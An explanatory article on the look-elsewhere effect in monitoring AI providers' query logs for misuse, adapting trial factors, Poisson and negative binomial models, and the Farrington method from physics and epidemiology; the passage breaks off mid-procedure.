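# The look-elsewhere problem in misuse monitoring: when a cluster of harmful queries in AI logs is real

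## Why a striking spike in flagged queries may be chance

Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI record what people ask their AI models and search those records for misuse, such as planning a cyberattack or asking how to make a poison. One sign they look for is a burst, a day on which a group of users sends far more suspicious queries on one subject than it normally does. A burst can mean that somebody has started a harmful project, but it can also happen by chance. A company that watches thousands of groups and subjects will sometimes see large bursts even when all its users behave exactly as before, just as somebody usually wins a lottery even though each player was almost certain to lose.

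Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and statisticians know it as a case of the multiple comparisons problem. Most of the methods for dealing with it come from physics, statistics and disease surveillance, and they transfer fairly well to other fields. *Discovery or fluke*, a Physics Today article on the statistics of particle searches, suggests using the same techniques on daily counts of hospital check-ins to look for a low-grade biological attack. Daily counts of suspicious queries have much the same form.

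### From conversations to counts

A provider's deployment log is the record it keeps of queries and answers from real use of its model. Nobody can read it all, so automatic classifiers, often smaller AI models, score the conversations and flag those that may be harmful. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among the company's tools, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material). Trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation in context.

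A flag is weak evidence of misuse, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on the safeguards around one of the company's most capable models, explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are likely benign so that fewer harmful ones are missed.

A single flag means little, so providers look at flags in groups. A monitor is the whole procedure from classifier to alarm. It sorts flags by query category (toxins, malware), by user population (free accounts writing in Spanish, or new business customers) and by time. The counts over time for one category in one population form a series, and the monitor raises an alarm when any series rises above a threshold.

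Somebody can write the list of categories beforehand, or software can derive it from the data, as Anthropic's Clio does. In the pipeline that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes, a language model first reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic and language. Another model turns the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts these points into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. Finally, a language model gives each cluster a title and arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse and colour by growth rate or safety classifier score.

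Grouping conversations can expose misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but when Anthropic's staff investigated, they found a coordinated operation and removed the accounts. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) describes embedding and clustering conversations as a common way to analyze language model use, including for safety monitoring.

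Clio is also cheap to rerun with different settings, and every extra run is another chance to find something odd. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which uses the system's newer name, Anthropic Insights, warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that differences in their size can reflect randomness in the language model's descriptions. Cluster titles also tend to make the contents sound worse than they are. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. A monitor that counts flags from day to day also needs fixed categories.

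Even fixed classifiers make systematic mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's rating of how concerning each conversation was. Across clusters the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged résumé advice, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also missed a lot, flagging only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are approximate because the ratings used for comparison also came from an AI model. Still, the flags evidently include a steady stream of innocent traffic along with misuse, and they leave some misuse out.

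### How rare the flags are

Providers publish many enforcement totals but very little about what share of their traffic they flag. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Counts in the serious categories are far smaller. Over the same six months, its classifier for previously unknown child sexual abuse material led to 2,018 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such cases, or about eleven a day. There were 193 reports of grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor, roughly one a day. These are reports rather than raw flags, and we can't calculate a rate per query from them without a total number of conversations.

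Figures for weapons are harder to find. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT such questions in about a year, which would be a few people a day at most.

If one report a day is spread over 25 user populations, each population gets one every three or four weeks. With counts this small, a few extra cases look like a surge. The harms that providers worry about most tend to have such small counts, so they are also where chance produces the largest percentage changes.

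### Nine flags in one series

All the calculations below use an invented log. The provider sorts flags into 40 query categories and 25 user populations, which gives 1,000 series. Each series averages two flags a day, but one day one of them has nine.

Whether nine is surprising depends on the background model: the estimate of how many flags a series would show, and how much they would vary, if there were no new misuse. The simplest background model assumes that flags arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. Counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k flags, with an average of two, is

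e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

Adding this up for nine, ten, eleven and so on gives 0.000237, or about one in 4,200. This is the local p-value, the chance under the background model of a count at least this high at one place fixed in advance. An analyst who had watched only this series would expect such a day about once in eleven and a half years, and would be right to take notice.

The monitor, however, was watching 1,000 series and would have reported nine flags in any of them. If the series are independent, the chance that none reaches nine on a given day is (1 − 0.000237)^1000, or 0.79, so at least one reaches nine by chance on about 21% of days. This 0.21 is the global p-value, the chance under the background model of an excess at least this striking anywhere in the search. Dividing the global p-value by the local one gives the trial factor, here about 890. It is slightly below 1,000 because two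 or more series reach nine together on some days. Over a year, the log produces about 87 such counts on about 77 days, with no misuse behind any of them.

Physicists usually convert p-values into sigmas. The p-value of a Z-sigma result is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, lands at least Z standard deviations above the average. Three sigma corresponds to a probability of about one in 740, and four sigma to one in 32,000. Five sigma, the usual bar for claiming a new particle, is about 3 in 10 million; CERN Courier's *Five sigma revisited* compares it to calling 22 coin tosses correctly in a row. Nine flags come to 3.5 sigma locally but only 0.8 sigma globally, which is too weak to mention.

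The same sums for other counts in the example log:

| Flags in one series in one day | Local p-value | Local sigmas | Global p-value, one day | Trial factor | How often somewhere in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.053 | 1.6 | almost 1 | 19 | about 53 times a day |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 218 | 4 or 5 times a day |
| 9 or more | 0.00024 | 3.5 | 0.21 | 890 | 87 times a year |
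| 11 or more | 0.0000083 | 4.3 | 0.0083 | 996 | 3 times a year |
| 13 or more | 0.00000021 | 5.1 | 0.00021 | about 1,000 | once in 13 years |

The trial factor changes from row to row, so analysts can't calculate it once for a search and apply it to every excess. For example, ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, reported a significance of 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 globally. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) derives a trial factor of about 100 from those figures. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives about 26 for the same search, but calibrates it at a threshold of three sigma. In searches of this type, the trial factor grows with the height of the excess, which explains at least part of the difference.

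The example assumes that flags arrive independently and that the series are independent of each other. Flags in a real log often arrive in clumps, because one persistent user can set off several in an afternoon. This overdispersion (more variation than a Poisson distribution allows) makes counts of nine more common than the table indicates. The series also move together when the same event drives many of them, so 1,000 series may amount to fewer than 1,000 separate chances.

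### Rosenfeld's hundred thousand bumps

The name "look-elsewhere" comes from physicists searching the rest of a plot when the region they targeted shows nothing. In *A History of Disasters*, a lecture on statistical mistakes in physics, Barlow (2025) imagines a physicist who does this and sees "something interesting elsewhere in the plot". Barlow adds that with 100 bins to look at, at least one is pretty likely to have a p-value below 1% by chance.

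The look-elsewhere argument goes back at least to the 1960s, when physicists kept finding particles in one experiment that failed to appear in the next. They searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms. For each collision, they added up the energies of the fragments to get a mass, then plotted the masses from many collisions and looked for a pile-up at one value. In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, Rosenfeld (1968) set out to count how many bumps across the whole field could have fooled physicists.

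By Rosenfeld's count, laboratories worldwide measured about 2 million collisions a year, which together gave some 35 million possible combinations of fragments. A typical published histogram held about 2,500 entries, so physicists were producing around 15,000 histograms a year. Each had about 40 bins, so it could show a bump one bin wide in 40 places, a bump two bins wide in 39, and so on. Physicists use some judgement about which bumps to believe, so Rosenfeld guessed that each histogram had only 10 to 100 deceptive fluctuations. The low end gives 150,000 a year, which Rosenfeld rounded down to "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year".

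At odds of one in 32,000, the field should then expect several four-sigma flukes every year and hundreds at three sigma. The published claims for the exotic particles matched that expectation reasonably well, and Rosenfeld concluded that there was no evidence for any of them. Rosenfeld admitted having no good figure for the number of bumps per histogram, which is the weak spot in the estimate, but a number ten times higher would only have strengthened the point.

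A colleague, Gerry Lynch, tested the same thing on people. When a physicist had a four-sigma peak, a sceptic drew a smooth curve through the data and fed it to Lynch's computer program, which generated 100 random histograms from that curve and hid the real one among them. The two then asked other people to pick the most surprising histogram, and those people often picked a fake. According to Grosso and colleagues, the first time this was tried, the physicist judged two of the fakes to be significant and dismissed the rest, including the real data. A provider could run the same test on a chart of flags before calling a meeting about it.

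Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. With 100,000 potential bumps a year, a five-sigma fluke should occur only about once in 35 years. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls the threshold "crude protection", which seems fair because it stood in for a trial factor that nobody could then compute for an individual result. In the example log, this threshold would mean ignoring everything below thirteen flags, so a modest but real campaign would go unnoticed.

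Rosenfeld advised experimenters who saw a smaller bump to repeat the experiment. That advice is hard to apply to misuse monitoring. A real particle will still be there next year, but a provider cannot collect last Tuesday's queries again, and whoever sent the nine queries may have finished or moved to another account.

### Chance, benign surges and misuse

For Rosenfeld's purposes, a bump in a mass histogram was either a particle or a fluke. A burst of flags can also be a benign surge, a real rise in flags with a cause other than misuse. In practice, this may be the most common explanation for large bursts. An analyst looking at nine flags therefore needs to ask first whether the count is unlikely by chance, then whether something harmless explains it, and, if nothing harmless does, whether it is misuse. This order makes sense because checking for chance requires only the counts, while establishing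 misuse usually requires a person to open users' private conversations.

Statistical tests can only assess whether a spike is due to chance. A tiny global p-value means that the background model fits badly, which can happen for mundane reasons such as a classifier update. When Anthropic put a new cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, the company acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in testing. A change of that size in the opposite direction would raise a series in the example log from two flags a day to thirteen, which is past five sigma every day, even if users were asking the same things as before.

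Gaps in the log can also cause misleading spikes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both blocking and logging for contractors who tested Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026, so nobody recorded flags on their traffic. If a provider repairs a gap like this, the log starts to include flags it had been missing, and the count can jump overnight.

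Outside events can also cause a spike. Before the American elections of 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for election-related abuse. Much of what they found was people asking how the political system works or wanting help with academic data analysis. But some clusters led to closer review and account removals, mostly for generating campaign material.

Some bursts do come from real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by criminals and suspected state-backed groups that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a deployment log, such traffic would appear under a legitimate customer's name, and a sudden rise in that customer's flags might be the only sign of the misuse.

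People have to read the conversations to decide whether a burst is misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic takes no automated action based on Clio's clusters alone. Enforcement decisions can still be wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans.

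## Estimating how many flags to expect

The nine flags in the example log had a local p-value of one in 4,200, but that figure is correct only if the background model is right that flags follow a Poisson distribution with a steady average of two. If the true average has risen to 3.4, nine or more flags are 35 times as likely. If the average is right but flags arrive in clumps, nine or more can be 45 times as likely. Applying a trial factor doesn't correct either error, because it multiplies whatever local p-value the background model gives.

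The same problem occurs in disease surveillance. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, compared methods that search a map for unusual clusters of hospital visits or medicine sales. To allow for the many regions searched, analysts usually simulate datasets with no outbreak and count how often the highest-scoring cluster in a simulated dataset scores above the highest in the real data. But the simulated data come from the background model, so they share its errors. Neill found that this procedure can give high false-positive rates, and recommended comparing scores with real past data where enough exists.

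### Queries, conversations or accounts

A provider can count flagged queries, flagged conversations, or accounts with at least one flag, and the choice greatly changes the numbers. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages showed signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania. A user who sends a hundred messages in a week can count towards the first figure because of one message.

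Queries are usually the worst unit to count. Someone who rewords a refused question eight times produces eight flagged queries, but an analyst learns little more from them than from one. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages, so a classifier that reads each query alone will miss some. Counting conversations helps with both problems.

One person can still open eight conversations, though, and a few clients often send most of the traffic. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed request logs from Alibaba's cloud service and found that 29 of one model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of its requests. Counting accounts prevents a single busy client from creating a surge in the count. But it also hides a user who sets off thirty flags in an afternoon, which a provider would want to know about.

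An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. On one popular model, they saw many accounts become active at about the same time, and suggested that somebody might be spreading traffic over several accounts to get around the platform's limits. It is probably sensible to count both conversations and accounts, though scanning both enlarges the search space.

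Any unit of counting needs a rule for duplicates. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 child-safety reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. OpenAI explains that a report can contain several items and that the same item or user can appear in several reports, so the similar totals don't mean that each report covered one item. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* (Enki, Noufaily and colleagues, 2013) describes intensive checks for duplicates as laboratory reports arrive, before anyone counts them.

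### Weekly cycles, growth and holidays

In Nixon and colleagues' data, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings and fell at weekends. Suppose each series in the example log averages 2.4 flags on a weekday and one on a Saturday or Sunday, which still averages two a day over the week. Nine flags then have a local p-value of about one in 1,160 on a Wednesday and about one in 890,000 on a Sunday. A monitor that ignores the day of the week raises too many alarms from Monday to Friday and misses small campaigns at the weekend.

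Even when the expected counts are right, extra cases are harder to detect on busy days. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (Nordin, Goodman and colleagues, 2005) added patients from simulated anthrax releases at a Minnesota shopping mall to real clinic records. At one infection rate, the surveillance system detected every Sunday release but only 35% of Tuesday releases, even though it allowed for weekly patterns. It did best when the extra patients arrived mainly at weekends, when most clinics were closed and there were few ordinary patients to obscure them.

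To account for the weekly cycle, Neill tested a simple method that averages the counts from the last 28 days, then multiplies by a day-of-week factor estimated from 12 weeks of data. Because the average lags behind changes in traffic, the expected count is too low while traffic is rising, which causes false alarms, and too high while traffic is falling, which hides real clusters.

Counts can grow quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, up 69% in a year. The totals don't show how much of the rise comes from more abuse, more users or better detection, but the expected count is the same whatever the cause. At 69% annual growth, a series averaging two flags a day would average 3.4 a year later. Extending a trend line is also risky. Traffic on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied rose until late summer or autumn 2025 and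 then declined, so a line fitted to the rise would soon have been far too high.

Holidays need separate treatment. The English laboratory counts dip every Christmas, and Enki and colleagues left out the weeks on either side of New Year when they studied how the counts vary. A provider with only one or two Decembers on record can't estimate a holiday effect precisely, and may do better to leave those days out of the baseline and raise the threshold during them.

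### Classifier and model updates

The update that cut Anthropic's diverted biology queries by 85% was unusually large, but providers often make smaller adjustments. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and that it was tuning the thresholds. A more sensitive threshold produces more flags from the same conversations.

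Dividing flags by total traffic does not solve this, and it can create new errors. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for daily Covid cases in 316 English local authorities. At first, the monitor scaled the expected number of cases in proportion to the number of tests. In March 2021, testing rose sharply when schoolchildren began taking regular rapid tests. When testing fell back about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and the monitor rated more areas red. Simms and colleagues judged these swings spurious and removed test numbers from the model, and their example area then went from red to green.

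The same thing would happen if a provider gained a business customer that sent a million coding requests a day. Poison flags per thousand conversations would fall when the customer arrived and jump when it left, even if the number of questions about poisons stayed the same.

When a provider updates its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations to correct the baseline, a check epidemiologists can rarely make. If the new version flags 30% more conversations in some category, the analyst multiplies that category's old baseline by 1.3. The analyst has to calculate this ratio separately for each category and language, since an update seldom affects them all equally. Re-scoring doesn't work for updates to the chat model itself, because a new model gives different answers and users ask it different questions. After such an update, the analyst needs a new baseline.

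A provider must also count past and present flags by the same rules. New York City's health department found that its alarm system compared recent cases, many still awaiting confirmation, with past cases from which staff had already removed mistakes. According to *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City* (Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), this mismatch accounted for 21 of the 134 alarms the old system would have raised in twelve weeks. A provider creates the same mismatch if it compares today's raw flags with past flags from which reviewers have removed errors.

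### Keeping past misuse out of the baseline

Past misuse left in the baseline raises the expected count, which makes new misuse look normal. Suppose a series normally gets two flags a day, a campaign added ten a day for a week, and the monitor averages over the last 28 days. The expected count rises from two to 4.5. If the campaign resumes at the same strength, a day with twelve flags has a local p-value of about one in 400, compared with one in 730,000 with a clean baseline. In New York, the old system missed an increase in Legionnaires' disease in the Bronx because of an earlier increase in 2009.

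The department replaced any four-week count more than four standard deviations above average with the average for the same weeks in other years. Together with other corrections, this cut the alarms from 134 to 74. Levin-Rector and colleagues report that the share of false alarms fell from 28% to zero, but they counted a cluster as true if no known bias explained it, so a system with those biases removed could hardly raise a false one.

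Removing too many days is just as harmful. In an innocent series with an average of two flags a day and a variance of four, deleting every day with seven or more flags removes about 3.5% of the days. The average falls only to 1.8, but the variance drops to 2.6, so the monitor will then raise alarms on ordinary busy days.

Providers can be more selective than this, because they often know which accounts they banned for misuse and can remove only those flags. But this recreates the New York mismatch in another form, because the history no longer contains the abusers the provider caught, while today's count still includes some it will catch next month. One precaution is to leave a gap between the baseline period and the present. Simms and colleagues fitted their model to days 15 to 56 before the present, so the latest two weeks could not raise the baseline they were compared with. The gap makes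 forecasts less accurate. Their typical error was about 40 cases a day one day ahead and 103 a day two weeks ahead, against an average of 216 cases.

### Why flags arrive in clumps

The figure of one in 4,200 comes from a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The variance of flag counts rises above the average when one account sets off several flags or a news story sends many users to the same subject. The ratio of variance to average is called the dispersion, φ, which is one for a Poisson distribution and higher for overdispersed counts.

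Published studies of language model traffic cover all requests rather than flagged ones. Xiang and colleagues found that a Poisson process often fit request arrivals poorly, and traced the bursts to a few large clients. The Poisson process fit fairly well for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, where traffic was less concentrated. *FineServe* (2026) reports that burstiness is a stable property of the traffic rather than the result of a few unusual days.

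These findings carry over only partly to flags. The bursts often last seconds or minutes, and a daily count smooths many of them out. Swings in total traffic also matter less when flags are rare. If traffic swings by 30% from day to day, and flags are a fixed random share of it, the variance of a series averaging two flags rises only from 2 to 2.36. In a series averaging 200, the same swing makes the variance 19 times the average. Organisms in the English data follow this pattern. Of those modelled, 59% were overdispersed, and a Poisson model tended to fit more common organisms worse. In a small series, then, overdispersion has to come mostly from accounts that send several flags or from sudden interest in the flagged subject itself.

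The usual replacement for the Poisson distribution is the negative binomial. For an average of μ, and with r = μ / (φ − 1), the chance of exactly k flags is

Γ(k + r) / (k! × Γ(r)) × (1/φ)^r × (1 − 1/φ)^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. As φ approaches one, this turns into the Poisson formula.

Suppose the series in the example log still average two flags but have a variance of four. Then φ and r are both two, the formula simplifies to (k + 1) / 2^(k+2), and the chance of n or more flags is (n + 2) / 2^(n+1). For nine flags that gives 11/1024, or 1.1%, about 45 times the Poisson value. The gap widens quickly at higher counts:

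| Flags in one series in one day | How often somewhere in the log, Poisson | How often somewhere in the log, negative binomial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 53 times a day | 109 times a day | 2 |
| 7 or more | 4 or 5 times a day | 35 times a day | 8 |
| 9 or more | 87 times a year | 11 times a day | 45 |
| 12 or more | once in 2 years | 620 times a year | 1,250 |
| 23 or more | practically never | once in 2 years | enormous |

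To get fewer than one false alarm a year across all 1,000 series, a provider needs a threshold of 12 flags under the Poisson model and 23 under the negative binomial. If it chose 12 but the flags were overdispersed, it would get about 620 false alarms a year, 1,250 times as many as the Poisson model predicts. That factor is larger than the trial factor for searching all the series.

A little clumping is enough to raise the variance of a series averaging two flags a day from two to four. The negative binomial with that mean and variance describes a series in which about 1.4 accounts a day set off flags. Of those accounts, 72% set off only one flag, 18% set off two, and the rest set off three or more. An analyst could easily read through such a log without noticing anything unusual. A quick test, which *How Do Childhood Diagnoses of Type 1 Diabetes Cluster in Time?* applies to medical diagnoses,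 counts the pairs of cases that fall in the same period. A Poisson series averaging two flags a day has an average of two same-day pairs a day, while a series with the same mean and a variance of four has three.

If repeat flags from the same accounts were the only cause, counting accounts instead of flags would restore the Poisson distribution, and a threshold of ten accounts would keep false alarms under one a year. That is a strong argument for keeping an account count, but it wouldn't help with news stories, which also raise the number of accounts. The same negative binomial formula also fits a series whose underlying rate changes from day to day, so a histogram of one series can't show which cause is responsible. Comparing series across the log shows the difference, because a news story raises many of them at once.

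### The Farrington method

Health agencies have had to build background models for thousands of series at a time, with nobody available to tune each one. The most widely used solution in Europe is the Farrington method, which has scanned laboratory reports in England and Wales since the early 1990s. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) set out the original version, which works on weekly counts:

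1. Take the current week of the year and the three weeks on either side of it, in each of the last five years. This gives 35 past counts from the same season.
2. Fit a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time, dropping the slope if there is no significant trend. Estimate the dispersion φ from the scatter around the line, and never let it go below one.
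3. Work out how far each past count lies above the line, in units close to standard deviations. If the distance s is more than one, give that week a weight proportional to 1/s², so that a week three units too high counts for about a ninth as much as a normal week. Fit the line again with the new weights and repeat until it settles.
4. Extend the line to the current week to get the expected count μ, and calculate an upper limit U that the count should exceed only rarely, usually 0.5% of the time.
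5. Divide the current excess, the count minus μ, by U − μ. A score of one or more puts the disease on a list for epidemiologists to review, with the highest scores at the top. Diseases with fewer than five cases in the last four weeks stay off the list.

The upper limit is

U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ + v) / μ]^(3/2)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that matches the chosen rate (2.58 for 0.5%), and v is the variance of the estimate of μ. The formula uses these powers because Poisson counts raised to the power 2/3 are roughly symmetric, which makes a normal distribution a fair approximation.

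This version raised too many alarms. About one ordinary week in six lies more than one standard deviation above its expected value, so step 3 discounted a lot of normal variation. The method also relied on only 35 weeks of data. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) revised the method to reduce false reports while keeping the power to detect real outbreaks. The revised method uses every week of the last five years, with a separate seasonal level for each of ten periods in the year. It always includes a trend, and it reduces a week's weight only when s exceeds 2.58. One form also takes U directly from the negative binomial distribution.

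Enki and colleagues compared the versions on data in which they knew where the outbreaks were. They separated twenty years of real counts into background and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two back together. The original method raised a false alarm in 1.63% of outbreak-free weeks, and the negative binomial version in 0.76%. The negative binomial version also detected fewer outbreaks, 51% compared with 57%. England's public health agency accepted the lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms and adopted the negative binomial version.

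The negative binomial limit matters even more in a search through a large log than these figures suggest. With an average of two and a variance of four, the formula for U gives a threshold of about nine flags at the 0.5% setting, which counts actually reach 1.1% of the time. That error may be tolerable, but if the provider wants one false alarm a year across 1,000 series, the formula gives a threshold of 17, which this log would reach about 26 times a year. The approximation gets worse further out in the tail, where a provider that searches many series has to set its thresholds.

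Much of the method suits query logs. It handles series of very different sizes, allows for overdispersion, limits the influence of past misuse, and produces a ranked list for people to check. The main problem is that query logs lack the five years of stable history it uses. Nixon and colleagues saw the most popular models on their platform change within a year, and a classifier may not last that long. The version that Simms and colleagues built for Covid is a better template. It uses 42 days of data, a straight-line trend and a separate level for each day of the week. A provider would add a term for the classifier version.

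The method does not work for very rare flags. Of the 2,304 diseases in the English comparison, 1,345 never reached five cases in any four weeks, so no version of the method could have raised an alarm about them. Epidemiologists investigate every case of certain dangerous diseases, and a provider that gets one credible bioweapons flag a month can investigate each of those too.

### Checking local p-values on quiet days

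An analyst can test the finished background model before relying on it. If the model is right, local p-values from days without new misuse are uniformly distributed, so 10% fall below 0.1 and 1% below 0.01. The analyst takes a quiet stretch of the log that was not used to fit the model, calculates a p-value for every series on every day, and draws a histogram, which should be flat. The analyst should choose the quiet days by date or from past investigations, because choosing them for their low counts would push the p-values towards one. The same days can later be used for a null replay, which tests the complete monitor.

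Small counts need one adjustment. In a Poisson series averaging two flags a day, three flags have a p-value of 0.32 and four have 0.14. No p-value can fall in between, so even a perfect model gives a histogram with gaps. The standard fix is to give each day with three flags a random value between 0.14 and 0.32, and to treat other counts the same way. The random values are only for checking the model, because an alarm should not depend on a random number.

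If the p-values pile up near zero, the expected counts are too low, perhaps because traffic has grown. If they pile up near one, the expected counts are too high, as they would be if the baseline included an old campaign. P-values crowded towards both ends mean that the model allows too little variation, and p-values bunched in the middle mean that it allows too much. Errors can also cancel out in a combined histogram, for example when weekday p-values are too low and weekend ones too high, so the analyst should draw separate histograms for each day of the week, category, population and classifier version.

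In the example log, 28 quiet days give 28,000 counts, each with its own p-value. The Poisson model predicts that about seven of these counts will be nine or more. If the variance is four, about 300 will be.

Some common methods fail this check. One rule raises an alarm when a count exceeds the average of the last seven days by three standard deviations, which should happen 0.135% of the time. Allévius and Höhle (2018), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculated a false-alarm rate of 0.68% for a series averaging about seven cases, and 9.5% when the counts were a quarter of that size, close to the level in the example log. The revised Farrington method can fail too. In simulations of many separate sites, *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* found a false-positive rate of around 17% instead of the intended 2.5%.

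The threshold of 23 flags depends on events with a chance of about one in 700,000, and 28,000 p-values are too few to test the model that far into the tail, even if their histogram is flat. The provider has to trust the shape of the negative binomial tail. In the English data, the skewness of the counts departed from the negative binomial pattern for about half of the 1,001 organisms that Enki and colleagues tested, though usually by a moderate amount. The analyst can at least check the smallest p-values. The smallest of 28,000 should be around one in 28,000, and if several are below one in a million, the model's tail is too short, even if the rest of the histogram is flat.

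## Counting the windows, populations and categories searched

Once the local p-values are trustworthy, the analyst has to work out how many chances the scan had to produce one as small as the one observed. That was easy for the nine flags in the example log, because the monitor checked 1,000 independent series once each. Real monitors also add up flags over several days and over groups of related categories, and the same users turn up in several series, so many of the tests partly repeat each other. A correction that treats every test as a separate chance makes real misuse look more like a fluke than it is.

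The simplest case is a single completed scan. A monitor that scans again every day has more chances to raise a false alarm, and those need a separate correction.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

Two formulas turn p, the smallest local p-value from N tests, into a global one:

Bonferroni: global p-value ≤ N × p

Šidák: global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The 21% for nine flags comes from the Šidák formula, which is exact for independent tests. Bonferroni gives 24%. Both give 0.83% for eleven flags, and the difference is negligible for rarer counts.

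For seven flags, Bonferroni gives 4.5, which is the average number of series that reach seven flags in a day, not a probability. The chance that at least one series reaches seven can't be higher than that average, and the average is the same whether or not the series are related. So the Bonferroni limit holds under any kind of dependence, while the Šidák formula needs independence.

Suppose the 1,000 series were 500 pairs of exact copies, because the classifier put every flagged conversation into two categories. The chance that nine flags appear in some series on a given day would fall from 21% to 11%, but the Bonferroni estimate would stay at 24%. The monitor would still raise about 87 false alarms a year, but they would come in pairs, on 41 days instead of 77. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would give the same global p-value, which here is 500.

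### Tests that partly repeat each other

Searches of a query log rarely duplicate each other exactly, but they often overlap. Two seven-day windows that start one day apart share six days, so if daily counts are independent, the correlation between their totals is 6/7. For windows that start d days apart, the correlation is 1 − d/7, falling to zero once they share no days.

Nested categories overlap too. If a fraction f of a parent category's flags normally comes from one subcategory, and flags arrive independently, the correlation between the two counts is √f. A "malware" category that gets 90% of its flags from "ransomware" has a correlation of 0.95 with it, so testing both adds little to testing one. In the example log, a category's total over all 25 populations averages 50 flags a day, and each series supplies two of them. The correlation between the total and any one series is only 0.2,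 so testing the total adds nearly one full independent test.

Users who appear in several categories are harder to handle with a formula. Someone who asks about phishing, stolen card numbers and malware in one afternoon raises the counts in all three categories together, and how often this happens depends on the provider's customers and how it defines its categories.

Grosso and colleagues show how much Bonferroni can overstate the trial factor when tests overlap. They simulated a search for a narrow bump on a smooth background and calculated the trial factor for an excess of about 3.2 sigma. It was 48 when the search tested 100 positions and rose only to 50 when it tested 350 over the same range, because the extra positions lay between the original ones and covered almost the same data. Bonferroni's trial factor rose from 100 to 350.

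### Counting upcrossings

Physicists usually avoid this problem by treating the search as a smooth curve. At each possible position of a bump, they calculate a score q, which in the simplest case is the square of the local significance in sigmas, so four sigma gives q = 16. The score rises and falls across the range, and they want to know the chance that it exceeds some high level c anywhere.

The statistician Robert Davies found a limit on this chance in work published in 1977 and 1987. A curve that is above c somewhere must either start above c or cross it from below, which is an upcrossing. The chance that it starts above c is just the local p-value, since the starting point is a place fixed in advance. The chance of at least one upcrossing can't exceed the average number of upcrossings, by the same reasoning as for Bonferroni. Therefore

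global p-value ≤ local p-value + average number of upcrossings of c

When c is high, two upcrossings in one search are so rare that the two sides are almost equal.

The average number of upcrossings at five sigma is far too small to count directly, since it would take around ten million simulated searches. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, got around this by counting at a low level and extrapolating:

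1. Simulate about 100 datasets that contain only background.
2. Calculate the whole curve of q for each one, and count how often it crosses a low level c₀ from below. They used c₀ = 0.5, or about 0.7 sigma, which most simulated curves cross several times.
3. Take the average count, N(c₀), and extrapolate it to the level of the real excess with Davies's formula, N(c) = N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).
4. Add the local p-value.

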